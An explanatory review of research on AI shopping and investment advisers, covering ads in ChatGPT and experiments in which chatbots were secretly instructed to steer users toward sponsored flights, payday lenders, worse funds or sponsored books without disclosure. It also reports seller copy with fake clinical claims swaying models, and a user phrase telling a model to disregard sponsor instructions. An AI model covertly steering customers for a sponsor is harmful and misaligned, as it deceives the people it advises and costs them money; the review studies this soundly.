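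A working paper by Yang, Gu and Chen (2023), *How and Why the Use of AI (vs. Human) Agents Influences Sales*, offers a reason why an AI seller might do worse. As Tannenbaum describes it, the paper analyses the commercial penalty for an agent that people see as single-minded in its pursuit of profit. A human salesperson works for commission, but he may also feel awkward about selling a customer headphones she doesn't need, which a machine does not. The lack of motives that makes a machine seem neutral therefore becomes a drawback once a company uses it to sell.

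Tannenbaum also cites Liu, Wang and Zhu's *You Plan to Manipulate Me* (2025), which applies persuasion knowledge theory to AI-assisted selling. The theory predicts that customers will resist such selling once they recognise its purpose.

By contrast, *Something Smells Fishy* (2025) reports five experiments in which people judged messages from AI sales assistants more credible than messages from human ones when a sales pitch was evident. How strongly people suspected an intent to persuade depended on both the type of assistant and indirect cues, such as company-specific information.

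The results may be compatible if trust depends on whose motive people have in mind. People may take an obvious pitch from a human as a sign that he wants the sale for himself, but take the same pitch from an AI as a sign only that a company is using a script. If they then learn that the AI's own goal is profit, they can no longer excuse the pitch that way. This is a conjecture, and the studies also measured different things. Credibility is a form of stated trust, and people can find a message credible without paying more for the product.

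Tannenbaum, whose employer has commercial ties to the sales agent Javo and a stake in the result, reports a field experiment on Javo covering 100 websites and 14.8 million visits. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval from 5.1% to 14.9%). Shoppers who chat with a shop's own agent can guess that the shop wants a sale, so an obvious motive does not stop such an agent from selling. But Javo may have sold more by answering questions, which would not require shoppers to believe it was neutral.

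### A chatbot whose owner gains from the choice

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether a disclosed interest changes people's choices when their earnings depend on those choices. In April and May 2026 they recruited participants online to set up a small savings plan. Each investor received 100 units of experimental currency, worth 25p, in each of six rounds, and decided once how much to put into an index fund every round. The investor then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same index and differed only in their fees. Provider A took 2 units from every instalment and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

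Both funds grow at the same rate, so which provider leaves the investor with more money depends only on the size of the instalment. If she invests 45 units a round with A, 43 go into the fund and she keeps 91% of what they become, which is equivalent to 39.13 units before growth. With B she keeps 39 × 0.97, or 37.83, so A is better. If she invests all 100 units, she keeps 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B, so B is better. The two are equal at about 66.7 units. Economists call the worse fund a dominated choice. Choosing between these funds is a cleaner test of advice than choosing between headphones, because nobody can prefer the worse fund as a matter of taste.

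The researchers compared four main groups:

- 300 investors chose without advice.
- 600 investors first chatted with an AI adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. A random draw decided which provider it promoted, and its instructions told it to steer the investor there subtly and never to mention this.
- 600 investors had the same chatbot, but the researchers presented it as their bank's. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider.
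- 600 investors chatted with another participant acting as a financial adviser, who earned £2.50 in the same way.

Investors in the last two groups read in the instructions that the bank or the adviser would receive a bonus, "the size of which depends on your choice of fund provider". The instructions did not give the size of the bonus or identify which provider would trigger it. A smaller fifth group of 200 investors chatted with people who work as financial advisers, on the same terms.

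The chatbot could give good advice. When the researchers asked the same model to pick the better provider in 1,000 test cases, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time. The table gives the share of investors who chose the better fund.

| Adviser | When the adviser promoted the better fund | When the adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
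| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay human adviser, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional human adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot with no stated interest raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

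Greubel and colleagues had predicted that investors would be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot, but the results did not support this. It was slightly more effective at promoting the better fund and about equally effective at promoting the worse one, and neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment could still have missed a modest effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, disclosure raised good choices by an estimated 0.8 points with a standard error of 4.0, so a benefit of up to about nine points is compatible with the data. Even a nine-point benefit would have undone less than a third of the harm.

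The investors' ratings afterwards matched their behavior. On a five-point scale, they rated the influence of the advice on their choice at 3.39 on average, whether or not the chatbot belonged to a bank. Their satisfaction with the advice was almost the same, at 3.87 when the chatbot belonged to a bank and 3.93 when it did not.

This is evidence against the idea that people followed the chatbot because they thought nobody gained from its advice. But the version of the chatbot with the disclosure was also the only one that came from a bank. Some investors may have assumed that a bank knows about funds, which could have offset any suspicion about the bonus. A version with a bank's name and no bonus would have separated the two effects. The researchers also ran the versions on different days instead of assigning participants at random, although adjusting for participants' characteristics hardly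 changed the results.

It is also unclear how many investors noticed and understood the disclosure, which appeared in the payment section of the instructions. The researchers checked understanding with two questions, about how often investors decide on their allocation and how much money they have to allocate, and neither mentioned the bonus.

### Paid human advisers

Human advisers with a disclosed bonus also moved investors towards the fund they promoted, but less than the chatbots did. Among investors who had read the same kind of disclosure, the bank's chatbot produced 9.9 points more good choices than lay advisers when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points fewer when promoting the worse one. Professional advisers were more persuasive than lay advisers, especially when promoting the worse fund, where they came within four points of the chatbots. With only 200 investors in the professionals'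 group, that gap is too small to distinguish from chance.

The experiment cannot confirm one possible reading of its results, that people discount a human's advice when they learn of his bonus but do not discount a machine's advice for the same interest. Every human adviser had a disclosed bonus, so without a comparison group whose bonus stayed hidden, we cannot tell how much disclosure reduced trust in the human advisers.

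The chatbot may also have succeeded more often because its conversations were more persuasive. Both kinds of adviser mostly made a clear recommendation and argued from the fees, and investors sent them about the same number of messages. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score the transcripts for persuasiveness from 1 to 9 without being told whether the adviser was human. The AI's conversations averaged 6.22 and the humans' 4.73. Allowing for this score shrank the chatbot's lead in success from 12.2 points to 2.2, or to 6.3 when the researchers also allowed for features of the language.

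GPT-5 mini scored advice it had written itself, which could have favoured the chatbot, but ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. The chatbot probably persuaded more investors because its arguments were better. The researchers point out that beliefs attached to the AI label, including the belief that AI is objective, could also have contributed, because the label and the text changed together.

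### When slanted advice still helps

If a disclosure doesn't protect investors, the value of the advice depends on how often the chatbot promotes the worse fund. A simple calculation gives the point at which the harm outweighs the help. Call the share of cases in which the chatbot promotes the worse fund q. Using the figures for the chatbot with no stated interest:

change in good choices = 23.6 × (1 − q) − 29.3 × q = 23.6 − 52.9q

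The change is zero when q is 23.6 ÷ 52.9, or about 45%. Good choices rise by 13 points if the chatbot promotes the worse fund in one case out of five, and fall by almost 3 points if it does so in half of all cases. The same calculation gives 48% for the bank's chatbot and 52% for the lay advisers. These differences mean little, because with sampling error alone the 45% figure could be anywhere from about a third to a little over a half.

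The average also combines two groups of investors who chose very differently. Without any advice, 87.7% of those for whom provider B was better chose B, but only 28.1% of those for whom A was better chose A. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people look for the lower management fee, which leads the first group to the right provider and the second to the wrong one.

| Chose the better fund | B was better | A was better |
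|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 87.7% | 28.1% |
| Chatbot promoted the better fund | 95.0% | 74.4% |
| Chatbot promoted the worse fund | 48.4% | 15.8% |
| Advice helps if the worse fund is promoted in fewer than | 16% of cases | 79% of cases |

These figures are for the chatbot with no stated interest.

People who would have chosen well alone therefore have a lot to lose from a biased adviser and little to gain from an honest one, while the reverse is true for people who would have chosen badly. If the shopper with $150 for headphones can already tell a good pair from a bad one, a chatbot that sometimes favours a sponsor is less useful to her than to a friend who would have picked at random.

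A real seller would probably promote whichever fund paid it, rather than promoting the better and the worse fund in a fixed proportion. Suppose the chatbot had recommended provider A to everyone. About 43% of investors had invested amounts for which A was better, so the chatbot would have helped them and misled the rest. Combining the figures for the two groups, the share of good choices would have fallen by only about 3 percentage points, but A's share of customers would have risen from about 19% to about 61%.

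An auditor who checked only how often customers ended up with the right product would have noticed little, even though the seller of the promoted fund would have tripled its business and the mistakes would have moved from one group of investors to another. Slanted advice also occurs outside experiments. Greubel and colleagues cite research on Indian life insurance in which agents on commission recommended policies that were strictly worse than available alternatives.

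### Why people say one thing and do another

A survey question about advertising measures attitudes, but an investor has to choose a fund, and suspicion of the bank does not tell her which provider is cheaper. The investors did not know which choice would earn the bank its bonus. Even if they guessed that it was the recommended fund, that fund might still have been the better of the two. More than a third of investors chose wrong without help. Someone who finds the fees confusing may distrust the adviser and still follow its advice because she has nothing better to go on.

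Timing also matters. In a survey, the pollster mentions advertisers and immediately asks about trust. The investors read about the bonus in the instructions, then discussed fees with a chatbot that never mentioned the bonus. Campbell and Kirmani's work on salespeople suggests that busy customers often fail to use what they know about persuasion unless the salesperson's motive is obvious.

A disclosure can work when it states the purpose. In the experiment on policy issues, telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them cut its effect on their attitudes by about half. The bank's disclosure mentioned a payment but didn't explain to investors what it meant for the advice. Even an explicit label may not be enough, since Greubel and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which disclosing sponsorship did not significantly weaken a chatbot's influence.

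Participants also had little to lose. At average returns, someone who invested everything lost about 6p by choosing the worse fund, and no investor could expect to lose more than about 9p. Participants earned £4.46 on average. Mayer and colleagues remark that people go along with someone they don't trust when they have little to lose, and that applies here. A shopper about to spend $150 has more reason to act on a suspicion. Losses are larger in real savings plans because small differences in fees compound over decades, but the customer sees only a fraction of a percentage point when she chooses.

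The investors were also not typical of the public. Their average age was 32, close to the age group in which PSE found the least concern about advertising, and about half of those who chatted with an AI adviser used generative AI daily or almost daily. People with less experience of chatbots might have reacted more strongly to the bonus.

Finally, when people say that advertising would reduce their trust, some may mean not that they would weigh the adviser's arguments more sceptically, but that they would ask a different adviser or none. The experiment could not detect this response, because every investor with an adviser had to send it at least one message.

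## How neutral are AI shopping assistants in fact?

AI shopping assistants are less neutral than people who believe in algorithmic neutrality assume, though advertisers paying for answers is not the best-documented reason. Companies that show ads in their assistants say they keep the ads separate from the answers. Outsiders can see the ad labels but cannot check whether money affects the answers. Chatbots also favour well-known brands without being paid to. In experiments, many models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when hidden instructions nudged them towards the sponsor.

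### How money reaches an assistant

Advertising is the most visible source of money. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, to American adults on its free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. The ads are labelled and separate from the answer. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it chooses them based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. A shopper who asks about headphones for a noisy train may see one pair recommended in the answer and an ad for another underneath.

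Advertisers bid for that space. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. Suppose one headphone maker bids $3 a click for an ad with a relevance score of 0.5, and another bids $2 for an ad that scores 0.9. In a typical auction of this kind, each bid is multiplied by its ad's relevance score, giving 1.5 and 1.8, so the second maker wins. It pays about $1.67 a click, just enough to beat the first. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auction.

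ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. On 31 August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ChatGPT ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. It introduced a visual ad format on 5 October. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform, which was to cover 89 countries. Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion, twenty times the August rate for ads.

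Advertisers now pay per click or for a result such as a sale in most ChatGPT campaigns. OpenAI therefore earns more when people respond to the ad, whichever headphones the answer recommends. This gives OpenAI no reason to favour a brand in the answer, but could give it a reason to prefer answers that leave the shopper still looking.

Checkout inside the chat is a second possible source of bias. Qiu and Mei list OpenAI's Instant Checkout, Microsoft's Copilot Checkout and Perplexity's Instant Buy among the services that let shoppers buy through an assistant. An operator that handles the sale can charge the merchant a commission, which would create a more direct conflict of interest than an ad does. If the commission were 4%, the operator would earn $6 on a $150 pair of headphones, $3.20 on an $80 pair, and nothing if the shopper kept her old pair.

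Businesses can also pay for conversations with shoppers. On 16 September OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an ad. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that the test involved selected advertisers in the United States. OpenAI labels these conversations, keeps them separate from the one the user started, and describes them as distinct from "ChatGPT's independent answers". A shopper can therefore get advice in the same app from both ChatGPT and a chatbot sponsored by a seller.

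Retailers run their own assistants. Amazon has built one called Rufus into its shop. Zac and Gal observe in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that advice on Amazon has become part of the search and is often the first thing a shopper sees. A retailer profits from the sale itself, so it has an interest in what shoppers buy even without advertisers.

Subscriptions are the source of revenue that conflicts least with good advice, because the fee is the same whichever headphones the subscriber buys. OpenAI shows no ads on its more expensive plans and promises to always offer a way to avoid them. Users of the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. However, an ad-free plan does not rule out commission on purchases, and most people in PSE Consulting's survey did not choose to pay for impartiality.

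### What the companies promise

Qiu and Mei collected the official positions of six assistants as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Commercial feature | What the company states |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below answers on the free and Go plans | Ads are labelled, separate and do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers | The whole conversation can trigger an ad, and an "ad voice" explains the connection |
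| Google AI Overviews | Search and shopping ads | Ads can appear above, below and, in some countries, within the overview |
| Meta AI | Help with finding products | Conversations may be used to personalise ads across Meta's platforms |
| Perplexity | Product cards and purchases in the app | An algorithm ranks the products, and advertisers cannot pay to appear among them |
| Claude | None | No sponsored links, no influence by advertisers and no unrequested product placements |

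Anthropic, which makes Claude, promises the most, excluding both ads beside the conversation and paid influence on the answers. OpenAI excludes only paid influence. In some countries, Google places ads inside the AI Overview itself, which makes them harder to distinguish from advice than ads in a block at the bottom of the page. Microsoft's "ad voice" also blurs the line between advice and advertising a little by explaining why the ad suits what the user was just discussing.

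Meta's position shows that an assistant can make money from shopping advice without any ads in the chat. A shopper could ask Meta AI about headphones, get an answer that no advertiser influenced, and then see headphone ads on Instagram. Qiu and Mei found no official statement on whether Meta sells placement in the assistant's answers.

A company's promise about ads in one product doesn't cover its other products. In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026), but it was already selling ads around its AI Overviews. People who use both may not know that the rules differ. Companies can also change their plans, and "no current plans" is a weaker commitment than Anthropic's statement that Claude will remain free of ads.

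OpenAI made a more specific commitment in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which it published before the first ads appeared. Its five principles cover its mission, the independence of answers, the privacy of conversations, users' control over ads and long-term value. On independence, OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers and that it optimises answers for "what's most helpful to you". On long-term value, it says that it puts users' trust and experience before revenue.

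With its promise about ads, OpenAI commits to what Phillips-Brown calls local neutrality. It has also called the answers "independent and unbiased", and by calling them unbiased it promises impartiality between brands as well.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with a free account can check that an ad has a label and stands apart from the answer. The independence of the answer is harder to check because it concerns what the chatbot would have recommended if there had been no advertising. Qiu and Mei express this as a difference between two probabilities:

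commercial influence = P(product recommended, with the commercial arrangement) − P(product recommended, without it)

Measuring an advertiser's influence on a chatbot's answers requires comparing the same user and conversation with and without the advertising relationship. Suppose a chatbot names a certain pair of headphones in 22 of every 100 conversations like the shopper's, and would have named it in 20 if its maker had not been an advertiser. The influence is then 2 percentage points, which the shopper could not detect from the one answer they see.

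Chatbots vary their answers to the same question, so even an outsider who could run both versions would need many conversations to compare them. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22%, at the usual significance level, would require about 6,500 conversations with each version. Payments that only decide between equally good products would probably produce small shifts like this one.

An outside researcher usually cannot compare an assistant with and without commercial influence, because only the operator can hold everything else constant. She could compare answers on plans with and without ads, but this would miss any influence built into a model that both plans share. She could also track how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after it begins to advertise there. But a company that starts a campaign on ChatGPT has probably started others too, and the resulting reviews and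 articles could change the answers even if OpenAI did nothing to favor the brand.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", that users dismissed few of them and that they were becoming more relevant. In August it said its measures of trust remained strong, but it did not publish them. Trust measures would not show whether the advice is neutral anyway, because people can be content with slanted advice, as the investors in Greubel and colleagues' study were.

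None of this is a reason to think that OpenAI is breaking its promise to keep advertisers from influencing ChatGPT's answers. A company whose users depend on its advice has a lot to lose from a leak showing that it sold the answers, and the public record of deployed assistants supports the promise as far as anyone can see. A shopper who believes the promise may be right, but she is relying on the company's word rather than on any neutrality inherent in machines.

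### Famous brands have an advantage that nobody pays for

Zac and Gal found that shoppers with a chatbot spent more money without getting anything better. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers instructed to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

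The groups that used AI, including those with unmodified chatbots, spent more than the search group. The increase was largest with the instructed version, at more than €1 on average. The items purchased had similar Amazon customer ratings in every group. People who used AI also reported lower trust and found the task harder, so greater stated trust cannot explain their higher spending.

Zac and Gal trace the difference partly to the products people saw. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots shifted attention to established brands, which often cost more. In large-scale simulations, a few of these brands dominated the top recommendations. The instructed version also used slightly warmer language. One chatbot suggested that a customer looking for a black T-shirt might want "something that feels a little more premium".

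A customer rating is a rough measure of quality. Someone who pays €14 for a T-shirt may expect more of it than someone who pays €8, so two shirts with 4.4 stars may not be equally good. Amazon's ranking is not a neutral standard either, since putting best sellers first helps products that already sell well. Still, the chatbots' preference for big names cost shoppers money, and this could have happened without OpenAI or Google gaining from it.

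Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested how strong that preference is. They gave three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash) lists of ten skincare products. One product came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine came from invented brands that the models did not recognise. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. A model with no preference would have recommended the real brand about one time in ten. The three models recommended it in all 670 trials.

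This advantage disappeared when the products differed. When an invented brand had better specifications than the real brand, the models chose the real brand in fewer than 5% of trials. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. With the smallest rating advantage they tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude. The overall pattern was the same for USB cables, where the real brand was Anker, and for batteries, where it was Duracell.

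Using a familiar name to break a tie can be reasonable. A real brand has customers who would have complained if its cream caused rashes, while an invented one has no history, so a careful human adviser might choose the same way. But the effect on the market can be severe. If nine small companies make products that look as good on paper as a well-known brand's, each might hope for a tenth of the recommendations, but in this test the unfamiliar brands got none.

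Zac and Gal's chatbots led people to expensive brands, while Chu and Hou's models dropped a famous brand for a discount of a few per cent. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Chu and Hou gave the models every product to choose from. In an ordinary conversation the chatbot has to come up with the products itself, and a low price cannot help a small brand that it never mentions. If this explanation is right, a shopper would lose more from the products a chatbot leaves out than from how it ranks the others.

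### Product pages written to sway a model

Sellers can influence a chatbot without paying the company that runs it. They write product pages in the style that models respond to, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. It grew out of the tricks websites use to rise in search results, and is one form of the gaming that some shoppers in Idea Grove's survey suspected.

Chu and Hou measured the effect of such writing by keeping the specifications of the two products identical and adding marketing copy only to the invented brand's description. The invented brand won about 4% of the time without the copy, 73% with a made-up claim of clinical evidence, and 51% with customer testimonials. Pressure to buy had much less effect. Warnings of limited stock, for example, raised the figure only to about 12%.

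The clinical claim had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15.3% discount. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because the evidence was made up, so an honest seller with a real study may gain less. The most aggressive version of the claim worked on GPT 92.5% of the time and on Gemini every time, but on Claude only 8.8% of the time, compared with 55% for a moderate version.

The advantage shrinks as competitors copy it. When one of nine invented brands used the clinical language, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to about 20%. The share recovered to 55% when three used it, 75% when six did, and 94% when all nine did. Once every description contained the same kind of claim, the models again mostly recommended the familiar brand. But brands that didn't use the language received no recommendations while others were using it, so each had a reason to adopt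 it. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off.

These models received ready-made descriptions in the question, whereas a chatbot that searches the web also finds independent reviews that may contradict the seller. Some publishers now offer to sell influence over that material too. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the British advertising trade body IPA, describes how TIME has created articles for AI systems in which brands can pay to include information. Perplexity has reportedly blocked the sponsored material. TIME can label it as sponsored on its own pages, but the label may disappear when a chatbot combines it with other sources into a recommendation. The shopper, and perhaps the chatbot's operator, would then not know that the recommendation includes advertising.

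### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

Operators control their assistants partly through a system prompt, instructions that the user normally does not see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether 23 models would use a conversation with a customer to serve a sponsor named in that prompt, and most did. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments in May 2026 with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models from the original study.

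In the main test, the system prompt told the model it was an assistant on a flight-booking site that had a sponsorship agreement with three airlines, and encouraged it to favour them. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model could choose between two flights with comparable schedules. The sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700.

The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in 53.0%. The rate ranged from 17% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-4o recommended it in 45% of trials, well below the roughly 71% implied by the original study. Maier, Sopa and colleagues suspect that OpenAI changed the model between the two studies.

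The researchers used another language model to judge which flight each reply recommended, and the percentages vary with the choice of judge. Three different judges, given the same replies from the open-weight models, put the share of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. The main figures come from the judge that found the lowest share, which was also the judge in the original study. Even by its count, nearly half of the replies recommended a flight that cost about twice as much for no evident benefit.

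With GPT-3.5, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. The customer's wealth had a much larger effect. The model recommended the sponsored flight to 10% to 15% of customers with $500 and to about 90% of those with $200,000. It mostly recommended the more expensive sponsored ticket to customers who could afford it, and did not behave as if it were maximising the site's income.

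The models did not show that restraint with other products. In another test, the system prompt instructed the model to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and the user described money troubles. The open-weight models promoted a lender in 95.8% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The models also tended not to explain why they were promoting something. When users asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, the open-weight models brought up the sponsored alternative in 42% of cases, and in 72% of those they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

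Maier, Sopa and colleagues then added a short sentence to the user's message to see whether customers could protect themselves. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
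| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The researchers credit the comparison table with nearly eliminating the sponsored recommendations, but the request in the last row also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The sponsored flight was always the more expensive of two with comparable schedules, so any model that followed this instruction would choose the other one, even without a table. The experiment therefore cannot isolate the table's effect. A table might help by putting the prices side by side, but a shopper who wants the best headphones for $150 is not looking for the cheapest pair, and her table would include only the pairs the chatbot selected.

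The request to disregard sponsors is more useful evidence because it did not mention price. It cut sponsored recommendations from about half to less than 4%, so these models could ignore the nudge when a user asked them to. But a shopper would have to suspect a sponsor before thinking to ask, and a stricter system prompt might have been harder to override.

Instructions from the operator were less effective. When the researchers told GPT-4o in its system prompt to act only in the customer's interest, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. When they told it to serve only the website's interest, the rate was 47%, about the same as with the sponsorship nudge alone.

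All of these results come from models that researchers had instructed to favour a sponsor. They do not show that any company has given ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini such instructions, and OpenAI's stated policy forbids favouring sponsors. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot could pick the better fund when nobody told it to promote one. But because the models followed instructions to favour a sponsor, an assistant's independence depends on its operator, who can remove it with a few sentences that customers never see.

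The test conditions are closer to ordinary use for a seller's own chatbot or a Sponsored Agent, because nobody has promised the customer independent advice. Researchers have separately used real choices to test whether shoppers notice steering when the label is missing or easy to overlook.

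## Do shoppers notice when an assistant steers them?

Most shoppers don't notice, at least when a chatbot does the steering and the purchase is small. In an experiment with e-books, 61% of the people who used a chatbot instructed to promote certain books chose one of them, but only 22% said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. Earlier audits had shown that many models will favour a sponsor when an operator tells them to, and this experiment shows that people often follow those recommendations.

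### Five ways to sell a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports two studies from early 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, averaging $7.40, and picked one to receive. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books it showed and marked them as sponsored. These were on average no better or worse than the others, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

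The researchers compared five versions of the shop:

- a search page that put sponsored books at the top of the results without saying so
- a chatbot that offered five books per request, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally
- a chatbot with instructions to push the sponsored books hard and never to mention the sponsorship
- a chatbot that also pushed them, but with a warning that it would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label beside each of these
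- a chatbot with instructions to push the sponsored books so subtly that nobody would notice

Each chatbot ran on one of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, assigned at random. Afterwards the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes marked the books that the chatbot seemed to favour. Detection accuracy is the share of marked books that were sponsored. People who said they had noticed no bias scored zero.

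| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

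Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference until the chatbot tried to persuade people. If 26.8% of people would have picked a sponsored book with the neutral chatbot, the persuading one swayed another 34.4 out of every 100, nearly half of those who would have picked something else. All five models had this effect. The share of people picking a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, but each model was tested on only about 80 people, too few to rank them.

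The accuracy scores are low mainly because so few people noticed any bias. Those who noticed the persuading chatbot's bias were correct on 80% of the books they marked. Those who noticed bias on the search page were correct on only 24%, barely better than guessing. Roughly one person in nine reported bias on the search page but couldn't say where it was, and the share was only slightly higher, about one in seven, with the subtle chatbot.

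The wording of the question may also have lowered the numbers. "Bias" is a strong word for a chatbot that seems to favor a book, and people who have just chosen that book may not like to think somebody talked them into it. They also had less reason to expect a sponsor in a university study than they would in a shop.

### Caveats for everything else

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers sorted their sales talk into eleven strategies, six that made a book more attractive and five that made it less attractive. Three language models coded all 1,207 conversations with a persuading chatbot, and a strategy counted only if all three found it.

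The chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and hardly ever for the others. They were also much more likely to link a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes. They gave the other books caveats and warnings, or a flat sentence that offered no reason to read them. Outright false claims were rare.

Playing down the alternatives predicted sales of sponsored books better than praise did. The researchers estimate that a chatbot that hedged about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one was 21 percentage points more likely to sell a sponsored book than one that treated them all alike. The figure was 19 points for flat descriptions of the other books and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. Praise was not significantly associated with sales, but the chatbots praised sponsored books so consistently that there were few conversations without praise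 to compare.

These associations may not be causal, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. For example, if a reader asked for a cosy mystery and the sponsored book was the only cosy mystery on the list, the chatbot would have had honest reasons for its caveats about the other four, and the reader would probably have picked the mystery anyway. When the researchers added measures of writing style to the analysis, the estimates for caveats and flat descriptions fell to 14 and 17 points and narrowly missed statistical significance.

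If the association is causal, it helps explain why so few people noticed. A chatbot that calls a pair of headphones "excellent, though some users find the band tight" sounds like a careful reviewer. To notice the steering, the shopper would have to know that users have the same complaint about the sponsored pair and that the chatbot left it out.

The subtle chatbots had instructions to describe all books at similar length. They still hedged about the unsponsored ones, but less often, and they rarely dismissed them in a single line. The researchers attribute a little over half of the 20.5-point drop in sponsored choices to such changes in tactics. The subtle chatbots still won over about one in five of the people who would otherwise have picked another book.

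### How much the warning and label helped

With the warning and label, sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference of 5.7 points that the researchers report is not statistically significant. The label may still have had an effect, because the researchers had recruited enough people to detect an effect of about 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one. The standard error of the difference is 3.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from a cut of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. A cut of five or six points fits the data better than no cut. But even a cut of 12.6 points would have left almost half of the shoppers choosing a sponsored book.

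One group used the unlabelled chatbot between 19 and 26 January 2026 and the other used the labelled one between 9 and 11 February, so people were not randomly assigned to see the label. ChatGPT's first ads appeared on 9 February. If publicity about them made the second group warier, some of the 5.7 points may be due to the news rather than the label.

The labelled chatbot also had different instructions. Instead of hiding the sponsorship, it had to disclose it whenever it mentioned a sponsored book. Sponsored choices fell by between 3 and 14 percentage points with four of the models, but rose from 47.6% to 60.0% with GPT-5.2. That rise may be chance, or GPT-5.2 may have promoted the books less strongly when it had to hide the sponsorship. Without GPT-5.2, the average fall would be about 10 points, but excluding a model after seeing the results can easily produce a false effect. The labelled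 chatbots also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Sixty percent of the people who received the warning and were shown the labels still said they had noticed no bias. Some may have overlooked both. Others may have noticed them but taken them for ordinary advertising, which they would not call bias. The researchers suggest that the label showed people a product's status but did not help them recognise the chatbot's arguments as persuasion.

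Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a disclosure that did point to the manipulative arguments. In their study, 488 people sought advice on everyday topics from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that flagged manipulative replies and let them open a reply to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without the interface. However, the interface could identify the tactics only because the chatbot recorded its plan before each reply, and a real seller's chatbot would not share that plan.

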